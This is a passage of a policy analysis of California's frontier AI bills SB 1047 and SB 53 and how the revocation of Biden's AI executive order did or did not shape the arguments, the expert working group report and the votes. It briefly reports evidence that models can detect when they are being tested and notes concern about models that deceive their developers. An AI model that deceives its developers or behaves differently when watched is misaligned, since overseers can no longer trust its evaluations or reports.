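Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), he agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but said that Congress had not done so and probably would not. He argued that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. He also said that the company had not criticized any provision of the bill. That is nearly true, but he went too far in treating the lack of criticism as an admission that the core provisions were reasonable.

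Wiener often said that SB 1047 only asked companies to keep their promises. Fortune (2024) reported that he called it a "light-touch" measure in line with the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others had already made. That description is fair for safety testing, which companies had promised to do and the bill would have made enforceable. It understates the rest of the bill, since yearly audits and lawsuits by the Attorney General would have been substantial additions to those commitments.

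OpenAI's argument about expertise has some force. The federal government has weapons scientists and intelligence agencies that California's Attorney General lacks. A state official trying to judge whether a model makes nerve agents easier to produce would need help, some of it from classified sources. But the argument supports federal regulation only if the federal experts have rules to enforce. In 2024 they could read reports about a model, and study it if its developer agreed, but they had no general duty of care to apply.

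Lofgren and Eshoo raised a different problem, that a model withheld in California could still appear online from somewhere else. To the worry about companies leaving, Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. That addresses a company that moves to Texas, but not a foreign laboratory that releases a model for free and does no business in the state. A federal law would have struggled with such a laboratory too.

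### Newsom's veto message

Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He wrote that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. As a result, he argued, strict rules would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

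Newsom did not present the federal programme as a better alternative on this point, and he could hardly have done so, since Biden's order used the same general threshold for computing operations as SB 1047. However, the order also set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, which could have caught a small, specialized and dangerous model that SB 1047 would have missed. This partly addressed his concern, but he did not mention it.

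Newsom also rejected the argument that California has no role in national security. He wrote that California might be right to act alone, particularly while Congress did nothing, but that its policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Newsom mentioned the AI Safety Institute only after stating that condition. He wrote that the institute "is developing guidance on national security risks", then cited the risk analyses that his own agencies were doing for California's critical infrastructure. He offered both as examples of expert work that could inform policymakers. He did not say that the guidance made a state law unnecessary or that SB 1047 duplicated it. His message did not mention Biden's executive order or its reporting duties.

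So the veto message is a poor source for the duplication objection. It is closer to Lofgren's argument about immature science, and a shared phrase is slight evidence that her argument reached Newsom. He described the institute's guidance as meant "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Lofgren had used the same words in August for the kind of AI governance she supported. The phrase is common enough that the match could be a coincidence.

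Newsom's veto message may not give all of his reasons. Wiener criticized the veto in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, blamed the tech industry's influence. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that the issue belonged at the federal level and saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

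Wiener also said that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Biden's order was still in force that day, and section 4.2 imposed binding reporting duties. Those duties didn't restrict what companies could do, so his statement is defensible on a strict reading of "restrictions". But a listener who didn't know about section 4.2 would have wrongly concluded that companies had no binding federal duties.

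### The warnings about the order

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He revoked it on his first day back in office.

The Republican Party (2024) pledged in its platform on 8 July 2024, "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". TIME reported that the promise worried some AI experts, and at the end of July Fortune (2024) covered it in a comparison of the candidates' records on AI. In the weeks after that, Lofgren, Eshoo, OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber and SIIA wrote letters against SB 1047. They all appealed in some form to federal work, but did not consider in their letters what would happen to it if Trump won.

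When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he argued that California should act because Congress was "paralyzed" and "the future of the Biden Administration's Executive Order in doubt", according to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. In the same release, he presented the bill as an extension of federal work, saying it would help turn the best practices of a new NIST-led consortium into law. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, said the bill "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off".

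Wiener was already making a version of the federal-gap argument eleven months before the revocation, while the order was in full effect. By August 2024 he relied mainly on Congress's failure to act, perhaps because that argument would hold whoever won the election.

The argument that an executive order made a state law unnecessary depended on the result of a presidential election less than three months away, and Trump had promised in writing to cancel the order. Nobody could have known in August 2024 that he would win, but a careful opponent of the bill should at least have mentioned the risk.

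The risk to NIST's guidance was smaller. The platform's short passage on AI does not mention the AI Safety Institute, which outlasted the order under a new name and with different priorities. Newsom had cited the institute and not the order, so the revocation weakened his argument less than those of opponents like OpenAI, which had put the order near the centre of its case.

### What remains of the objection

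The objection is stronger as a reason to wait. On this view, the federal government would soon have better tests and clearer guidance, and California could then write a law around them. Acting in 2024 risked writing immature ideas into law, and it would have exposed companies to lawsuits over an "unreasonable risk" that nobody could yet measure well. The bill allowed some flexibility, since a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. But a legislature that expected good federal standards within a year or two could reasonably have preferred to wait.

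NIST's planned guidance was voluntary, and the proposed quarterly reporting rule would only have required companies to answer questions. If both had arrived on time and stayed in force, companies would have had better advice on testing and a regular duty to report. They would still have had no federal duty to be able to shut a model down, hire an auditor or hold back a dangerous release. Congress would have had to pass a law to make those duties in SB 1047 redundant, and none of the bills on OpenAI's list would have done so.

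Gandhi pointed out that Congress could also preempt California's law if it disliked the law or later passed a better one. That makes a premature state law partly reversible, although companies would bear the costs in the meantime, and Congress may be as slow to displace a bad state law as it is to write a good federal one.

There was a reasonable case for simplifying SB 1047, or for delaying its audits until auditors had better standards. The case for California doing nothing was weaker, because it depended on federal legislation with no set date.

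After the veto, supporters of regulation pressed the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 to pass federal rules. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a letter reminding the members that they had cited federal work "as an alternative to California moving forward". The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, including the whistleblower protections, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI has since changed its position on state regulation and now supports the core requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws as "a de facto national standard".

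## How much did the federal change shape the working group's report?

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked for expert advice on frontier models. Biden's order was still in force and the presidential election was five weeks away, so the revocation cannot explain why the working group existed. It could still have changed what the group wrote, because the co-leads published their draft eight weeks after Trump revoked the order and their final report five months after.

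The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models described its plan on 11 December 2024 in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). It would review recent research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, share a draft in the first quarter of 2025, collect comments, and deliver a final report by summer. The group kept to this schedule. The update does not mention federal policy, although Trump had won the election a month earlier on a platform that included cancelling the executive order.

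The revocation came before both versions of the report, so comparing the two versions can only show how the group responded to later events. The draft is the better place to look for the revocation's influence.

### The March draft

*California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a newsletter from the state legislation tracker MultiState, summarized the draft's eight principles. The group advised policymakers to balance benefits and risks, use many kinds of evidence, act early, align incentives, put transparency first, protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, set up incident reporting, and choose thresholds that fit their goals. None of the eight concerns the federal government, and all reappear in the final report.

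MultiState found the draft surprisingly close to SB 1047, given that Li had lobbied against the bill. Wiener had included whistleblower protection, outside audits, published safety plans and incident reporting in SB 1047 while Biden's order was in force, so these ideas did not depend on its revocation. The working group may still have arrived at similar ideas independently.

In its draft, the working group based its case for urgency on technology. It warned that the opportunity to set rules early would not last, and that inaction would have very serious consequences if the people most worried about AI are right.

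The first reactions were not about the revocation either. According to CalMatters, Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the working group for reviewing existing laws so that new ones would not duplicate them. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, complained that it mostly urged the state to wait and see. He warned that if California held back, other states would set the terms. The loss of the federal order was an obvious argument for moving faster, but he did not use it in the statement CalMatters quoted.

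### The comments on the draft

The group received more than 60 submissions, and academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter. Bommasani and colleagues summarized them without naming anyone, but some organizations published their own submissions.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, came closest to arguing that states should fill a gap. It wrote that voluntary commitments are a poor foundation for managing AI risks because companies may drop them when their business incentives change, and it cited press reports that Google had broken a promise to publish reports on its major new models. It therefore saw a vital role for regulators, "including those at the state level". This argument concerns competition between companies and would have applied under either president.

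*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) dealt with liability, whistleblowers and thresholds, and none of its key takeaways concerned the federal change. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* recommended two federal sources on open models, one from the Federal Trade Commission and one from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Biden had commissioned the NTIA source in Executive Order 14110. Trump had revoked the order by then, but people were still using the research it had produced.

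Many of the other criticisms were practical. Some commenters wanted precise definitions of an "incident" or doubted that California had the technical staff to regulate AI. Others disagreed about whether compute thresholds were useful enough to keep despite their flaws. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that mandatory disclosure might conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The final report acknowledged that problem and suggested that courts are more likely to uphold rules requiring factual, uncontroversial information.

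### What the authors changed by June

In section 6.4 of the final report, Bommasani and colleagues listed their main revisions, several of which concern the federal government. They expanded the introduction's discussion of how state policy relates to policy elsewhere, "especially the federal government". They added material on state and federal regulation to several historical case studies. In the transparency section, they added references to harmonizing rules across jurisdictions and the idea that states could use existing technical expertise.

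The group therefore thought harder about federal policy between March and June. But it attributed the revisions as a whole to further review, feedback and the pace of change in frontier AI, without mentioning federal politics.

The report's clearest reference to the revocation is one adjective in a sentence about how governments have approached foundation models, which says the Biden administration addressed them under the "since-rescinded" Executive Order 14110. The report does not describe the reporting duties that ended with the order or say that California should replace them.

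Section 1.4, "Changes Since SB 1047 Veto in September 2024", covers only technical changes, though it would have been a natural place to discuss the revocation. It describes models that improve by using more computation while they run, and AI agents that can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It also cites new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them.

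The omission is only moderate evidence that the revocation mattered little to the authors, because they may have meant the section as a technical update from the start. A technical update also fits the job Newsom had given them. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and section 1.4 supplies that kind of evidence, which a change in federal policy would not have done.

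Other passages suggest the working group did not revise the report closely around federal events. The report uses Biden's order as an example of a compute threshold "as of January 2025", without repeating there that the order had ended. It also refers to testing by the "U.S. AI Safety Institute", two weeks after the Commerce Department renamed it. These are small oversights in a long document, but they would be surprising in a report whose main purpose was to respond to a federal retreat.

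### "Recent developments at the federal level"

In section 6.1, Bommasani and colleagues described comments that stressed California's importance to the American AI industry and advised the state to avoid overregulation. They added that these comments were "notably received prior to recent developments at the federal level", but did not say which developments they meant.

The dates make it unlikely that the revocation prompted the changes between the draft and the final report. The group released its draft on 18 March, and Bommasani and colleagues attached a feedback form that gave 8 April as the deadline for comments. Trump had revoked the order at least eight weeks before anyone commented on the draft.

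House Republicans' May 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years is more likely to have shaped the report than the January revocation. This is an inference, but it has some support from Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* (Field, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI policy conversations had "completely shifted on the federal level" since the draft, which rules out January as the turning point. He also said that California could lead a "harmonization effort" among states, which answers a common argument for the ban, that state laws would become a confusing patchwork.

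The ban would also explain why the authors noted the date of those comments. People who advised California in early April on how strictly to regulate might have given different advice in June, when it was unclear whether Congress would let the state regulate at all.

"Developments" could also refer to the renaming of the AI Safety Institute on 3 June, and since the word is plural, the working group may have meant both the renaming and the proposed ban. But the ban, unlike the renaming, would have affected California's power to pass a law, and it fits the revisions to the case studies much better.

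### Tobacco and the danger of weak federal rules

The most revealing of those revisions is in the tobacco case. MultiState quoted the draft as saying that the suppression of independent research "resulted in limited consumer choice and suboptimal social outcomes". The corresponding line of the final report adds that the suppression "undermined more robust state-level policy efforts to protect consumers".

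According to Bommasani and colleagues, there was strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this warning and fought stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packs. The federal labelling law also stopped states from requiring a different health warning on packs. Bommasani and colleagues describe this as weaker federal regulation preempting the states' attempts to respond.

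In the tobacco case, the federal government had acted, but its weak rule blocked stronger state ones. The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 left states as free to legislate as before. The lesson from tobacco therefore applies mainly to a ban on state laws and has little to do with the revocation. By the report's reasoning, a ban without federal safety rules would have been worse than the one-line federal warning on cigarette packs.

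The comparison with tobacco has limits. The working group wrote that AI companies do not necessarily share tobacco companies' motives, and some commenters pointed out that AI developers already publish safety frameworks and test results. States also kept other powers after 1966, even though federal law preempted one kind of state rule. In 1998, decades after the first warning, 52 state and territorial attorneys general settled with the four largest tobacco companies, which had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

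In the introduction, Bommasani and colleagues stated a related principle, that well-made state policies can protect residents while keeping "critical pathways for federal action that provide a comparable degree of protection to consumers". They would accept federal law replacing state law only if it protected people about as well. A legislator could accept that principle whether or not Biden's order was in force, since the order's confidential reports would not have matched the protection of a state law that required publication.

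The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described a later proposal that illustrates one form such a pathway could take. Under this plan from a frontier developer, Congress would write state laws like SB 53 into federal law and then preempt the states. Whether that meets the working group's condition would depend on how much of the state laws Congress kept.

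### Harmonizing with other governments

The report advised California to consider where its disclosure rules would overlap with existing ones and to harmonize them "where appropriate", so that companies operating in several places would not have to repeat the same work. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had cited the risk of duplicated work as a reason for California to hold back. The working group treated it as a drafting problem that legislators could mostly solve by aligning definitions and reports.

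In one list of governments starting to set global standards for frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues included American states, the European Union, Britain and China, "among others", but did not name the US federal government. It would probably have belonged on that list if the Commerce Department had finished its quarterly reporting rule. The omission may be the most plausible sign that the revocation affected the report. With the federal reporting duty gone, the report could discuss harmonization mainly as aligning with other states and foreign governments.

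The effect on the recommendations was probably small. If the quarterly rule had survived, the working group would have had good reason to advise California to accept the federal forms where the questions were the same, but it would still have had to address everything those forms left out.

### Could California borrow federal expertise?

After March, Bommasani and colleagues added a suggestion that states could use "the existing technical infrastructure and expertise of federal-level AI institutions" to carry out standardized risk evaluations. This partly answers OpenAI's 2024 complaint that state regulators would compete with federal agencies for scarce specialists. The addition is hard to reconcile with the view that the report was written for a state that the federal government had left to act alone.

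The suggestion was reasonable for technical methods. CAISI still had the task of writing guidelines, and a state can use published guidelines without permission. The centre also kept its access to at least one major developer. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had formally committed to working with CAISI to evaluate its models' national security capabilities.

Expecting CAISI to test models on California's behalf was much less realistic. The centre had no duty to share results with states, and a company might hesitate to give it early access to a model if a state regulator could end up with the results. This problem already existed under Biden.

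The centre's change of remit made the problem worse. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had just relaunched it with an attack on regulation and instructions to focus on national security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a federal government that "has actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A federal agency under that administration was unlikely to help California enforce such a law.

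CAISI's narrower focus also left out some of the working group's concerns. The centre could be a good source on biological weapons or hacking, where classified knowledge matters most. It was a less obvious partner on models that deceive their developers, a danger the working group discussed at length but which was not on the new list of priorities.

In June 2025, California could still use the federal government's public methods, but it could not count on federal cooperation. A prudent legislature would have written a law that worked without CAISI.

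### Would the recommendations stand without the revocation?

If Trump had not revoked Biden's order, the federal government would have kept receiving confidential reports from developers above the compute threshold. The working group's main recommendations would have overlapped with those reports to different degrees.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, pre-release testing, and their models' effects on society. They argued that journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm, especially when governments have few staff to look for it.

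The working group's main evidence was the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for effects after release. The Center for Democracy & Technology dated the index to May 2024, about four months after the Commerce Department surveyed AI companies under Biden's order. The lack of public information that the working group wanted to fix therefore existed while the order was in force.

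Section 4.2 of the order covered some of the same subjects, mainly security and red-team results, but the public could not read what companies reported. The working group accepted that companies should sometimes give sensitive information only to a government agency. If the federal reporting duty had survived, it might have met part of that need, but California would have had no right to the reports, and the case for publication would have been just as strong.

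The working group supported third-party evaluation, arguing that even an honest developer cannot find every danger in its own model. Outside researchers are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and do not depend on the company for money. But some companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so the group also supported a "safe harbor", or legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

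The revocation did not create the problem of outsiders' limited access to AI models, and keeping Biden's order would not have solved it, because the order did not require companies to grant access. The AI Safety Institute tested models only when companies agreed. Private testers had similar trouble. Field reported that METR, which tests models for OpenAI, complained of too little time and access when it examined o3.

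The revocation probably did make a small difference on whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues explained that existing laws often protect employees only when they report lawbreaking. A developer that ignores its own safety policy may act dangerously without breaking any law, so employees who report it could lack protection. Arnold and colleagues noted that California already protected workers who disclosed illegal conduct.

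While section 4.2 was in force, a company that hid its red-team results from the Commerce Department could have been breaking federal law, and an employee who exposed this might have been protected under existing rules. Once the reporting duty ended, withholding the results was no longer a violation. The revocation therefore slightly widened the gap in whistleblower protection that the working group had identified, although the group did not make this argument itself. Most of the gap already existed, because the order never required companies to follow their safety policies.

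The report proposed an incident reporting system in which developers would have to report a narrow set of serious events and users could report problems voluntarily. Officials would adjust the criteria as they learned more. The idea built on a recommendation from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, which some of the report's authors had helped write. Biden's order told the federal health department to plan a central record of harm caused by AI in health care, but it set up no such system for frontier models in general. The proposal therefore would not have been redundant even if the order had stayed in force.

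A better argument for federal incident reporting is that separate state systems would duplicate staff and each receive only some of the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents. A narrow reporting system for AI incidents would cost far less, but each state that built one would still have to pay people to read the reports. This is a reason to prefer a national system if Congress ever creates one, and it applied equally in 2024, before the executive order was revoked.

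The report would probably have made the same four recommendations if the executive order had not been revoked. It might have included more about using federal reports and avoiding repeated questions, and the case for protecting whistleblowers would have been very slightly weaker.

### The governor's press releases

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented the March draft as a success for the state. In its release, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), Newsom spoke of California's economic strength and its responsibility as the home of many leading AI companies. The release did not mention Trump or any federal retreat, although the executive order had been revoked only eight weeks earlier.

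The tone was completely different on 17 June, when the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) introduced the final report as a response to the president. Newsom accused him of taking the country "back to the past by dismantling laws protecting public safety". But the release was about the proposed ten-year ban on state laws, and again did not mention Executive Order 14110.

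The governor could have raised the revocation in March if it had been his main grievance. His language changed after California's own laws came under threat, around the time the working group was expanding its discussion of state and federal power.

The June release also gave a misleading impression of what the experts had written. Newsom's office warned that the ban would wipe out state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfake pornography and robocall scams. The working group had focused on frontier models and said it would not cover every way people misuse AI. Bommasani and colleagues did not name Trump in their discussion of federal policy or accuse anyone of dismantling protections.

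The working group's recommendations did not depend on the revocation, but the report's neutral tone doesn't prove that the revocation meant nothing to its members. Academics writing for a governor, with colleagues and funding in many places, have reasons to avoid attacking a president, so they may have left out some of what they thought.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was blunter, writing in a background paper for a hearing on AI that federal efforts to regulate AI "continue to be dismantled". In its analysis of SB 53, the committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the working group. Legislators could take the bill's main ideas from the report, but the report gave no support to anyone who wanted to justify the bill by the loss of Biden's order.

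## How did SB 53's supporters use the federal retreat, and did it decide the outcome?

Any argument for SB 53 based on the revocation of Biden's order had to come from the bill's supporters. Senator Wiener came closest to making one in April 2025, when the bill did not yet require developers to report anything. By July, when he added reporting requirements, he was relying on other arguments.

### April: whistleblowers and a public computing cluster

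The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 8 April, eleven weeks after the revocation. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes Wiener as writing that California's leadership on AI was "more critical than ever" as the new administration was "shredding the guardrails meant to keep Americans safe". He did not name Executive Order 14110. He probably had it in mind, since it had been the main federal measure on frontier models, but the phrase also fits the wider review of Biden's AI policies that Trump had ordered in January.

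The bill would not have restored any of those guardrails. It would have protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It would not have required developers to send the state any of the information that section 4.2 had required them to send the Commerce Department. Employees could have taken their warnings to federal authorities as well as to the state Attorney General, so Wiener was still relying partly on federal officials to review them.

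Committee staff wrote that employees' warnings mattered because of a "regulatory vacuum." They seem to have meant a lack of legislation, since they also wrote that AI still had no comprehensive framework despite many bills around the country. The bill's sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and their allies called AI a "nearly unregulated industry." Like the working group, they also pointed out that whistleblower law might not cover conduct that was dangerous but legal. Both statements would have been almost as accurate in December 2024, because Biden's order required reports but did not forbid dangerous conduct.

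The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to SB 53. The chair put the bill on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that a committee passes together without debate, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) had described the bill as a slimmed-down version of Wiener's failed 2024 bill.

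LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the main votes:

| Date | Body | Main contents of the bill | Yes–No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | Whistleblower protections and CalCompute | 13–0 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | The same | 13–0 |
| 28 May | Full Senate | The same | 37–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | The same | 12–0 |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Published safety protocols and incident reports added; audits added at this stage | 9–0 or 10–0 |
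| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Broadly the same duties | 11–1 |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Narrower duties, no audits | 12–1 |
| 12 September | Full Assembly | Final text | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Full Senate | Final text | 29–8 |

LegiScan gives both figures for 16 July, probably because a member added a vote later.

The unanimous votes are poor evidence that legislators wanted to replace the lost federal oversight, because until July the bill replaced none of it. Legislators had little reason to oppose a bill that protected whistleblowers, included plans for a public computer and had no organized opponents. The eight Senate votes against it came only after it was amended to impose duties on developers.

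### July: reporting duties without the federal argument

On 8 July, Senator Scott Wiener added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he relied on the working group's recommendations. He also cited growing evidence of risk and the safety commitments that companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. He argued that the bill would turn the companies' promises into law, so that a careful developer would not lose out to a careless one.

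He did cite one event in Washington, the U.S. Senate's recent 99–1 vote to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Wiener said SB 53 "builds on this vote for accountability". This is a stretch, since a senator can want states to be free to regulate AI without liking any particular state's law. He was also now welcoming the federal government's decision to leave states alone, after complaining in April about what it was taking away.

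For the committee hearing on 16 July, Wiener supplied a new statement of his reasons, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He began with the veto of SB 1047 and the working group, and he left out the line about guardrails. If the revocation had been his main reason for the bill, July would have been a good time to say so, because the bill now contained duties that overlapped with the lost federal ones, such as describing how a developer protects its models' weights. He could have presented these duties as replacements.

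The committee's staff did not make that argument. They supported nearly every new duty with a quotation from the working group's report. They wrote that the bill's scope drew on SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group. They did not list Biden's order, although it had used the same threshold as the bill, 10^26 operations.

The staff compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had passed, rather than with federal rules. The RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 allowed 15 days. The staff asked whether 15 days was too slow, and Wiener agreed to require a report within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The staff also cited New York in arguing for independent audits, which Wiener accepted on condition that they start in 2030.

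The bill's findings, in which the Legislature explains why a law is needed, are further evidence. The July text had more than a dozen. They covered the working group, the companies' voluntary commitments, California's leadership in AI and the growing evidence of catastrophic risk, but not the federal government.

In July, the bill's sponsors wrote of a "gap", complaining that companies were managing severe risks "without any requirement that they inform the public". Biden's order had never filled this gap, because companies' reports to the Commerce Department were confidential.

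Industry groups began opposing the bill after it gained safety requirements. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the safety protocols impractical. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced with one based on the number of computing operations. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that would oppose the bill unless he amended it. The coalition compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. It also quoted Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 and argued that SB 53 likewise focused on large developers and could miss dangerous small models.

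In the long extracts that the committee printed, neither group said that the federal government was already doing this work. The coalition suggested that the bill could anticipate future "national or international benchmarks" for measuring what models can do. This resembles the 2024 argument for waiting for federal standards, but the coalition offered it as advice on how to write the law.

### September: concessions and Anthropic's letter

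Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a second hearing on 11 September, listed thirteen ways he had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares some of SB 53's main provisions with those of SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 before 5 September | SB 53 as passed |
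|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutting down a model | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No such duty |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Revenue above which the fullest duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
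| Maximum civil penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who may change which developers are covered | A new state board | The Attorney General | The Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

Wiener's printed statement in September again left out the federal government. The wording of such statements is weak evidence, though, because legislative staff reuse them. On 12 September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed his July statement, which included a line about sending incident reports to the Attorney General. He had amended the bill a week earlier to send them to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

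Nobody mentioned Biden's order at the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), but Wiener did bring up federal inaction. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked how the law would reach companies outside California, Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, and that ideally there would be a single federal rule. But Congress had "never passed even a basic data privacy law", he said, "so I'm not holding my breath". He had said much the same about SB 1047 in August 2024.

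Anthropic wrote in support that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". This is the closest argument in the September analysis to one based on a gap in federal regulation. But it concerns how slowly the federal government reaches agreement, and Anthropic could have made it in 2024, before the revocation. Anthropic spent more of its letter on competition. It argued that developers would be tempted to cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with rivals, and that a law binding all of them would reduce that temptation.

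The opponents who testified were brief and polite. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for his changes and referred the committee to a letter. In it, her organization, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made five main complaints:

- The law should cover risky models whatever the size of their developer.
- It should say more clearly that the original developer is not responsible for models that others have substantially changed.
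- It did not sufficiently protect trade secrets and security information, including the risk summaries that developers would send to the Office of Emergency Services.
- It gave one industry its own whistleblower rules when existing law was good enough.
- A fine of up to $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and companies should have 60 days to correct mistakes.

None of these objections was that SB 53 would duplicate federal oversight of AI. The closest was the complaint about whistleblowers, where the groups cited California's Labor Code and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as laws that already protected employees. Sarbanes-Oxley is a weak example because it mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

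The committee cut the beginning and end of the letter when it printed it, so the groups may have mentioned federal work in the missing passages. It was probably not one of their leading objections, because the committee kept the headings of the others. The analysis also lists opponents whose letters it does not quote, including the Consumer Technology Association, which had signed one of the 2024 letters appealing to federal work. The claim of duplication had clearly become less prominent since 2024, but some opponents may still have made it.

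The revocation is an obvious explanation for this change, because the presidential order on frontier models that OpenAI could cite in 2024 was gone a year later. But the bill had also become so mild that the industry had less reason to argue that states should pass no law at all, and the industry's allies had just tried to stop state regulation through Congress instead. Even so, the revocation may have done more to weaken the case against SB 53 than to strengthen the case for it.

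The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) records Macedo's as the only vote against. She had voted for the bill in another committee on 1 July, as had all three Republicans present, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). The developers' duties were added to the bill between her two votes and may have changed her mind, but she did not speak at the September hearing. Diane Dixon, the vice-chair and another of the three Republicans, asked whether the bill would stifle innovation and whether criminals would obey it, and then voted for it.

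### The governor's signing message

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. His comments on the federal government were the most influential because he had vetoed the previous bill and could have vetoed this one. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that California could offer a blueprint for AI policy elsewhere, particularly "in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework" and of national safety standards.

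In his message vetoing SB 1047 a year earlier, Governor Newsom had also treated inaction by Congress as an extra reason for the state to act. The absence of a federal law therefore cannot by itself explain why he signed SB 53.

One difference between the messages could reflect the change of administration. In the veto message, Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute's work on guidance. In the signing message, he mentioned neither the institute nor its successor, CAISI, and listed national safety standards among the things missing. He may have lost confidence in the federal experts, though the institute's guidance had always been voluntary, so he could fairly have said in 2024 too that there were no national standards.

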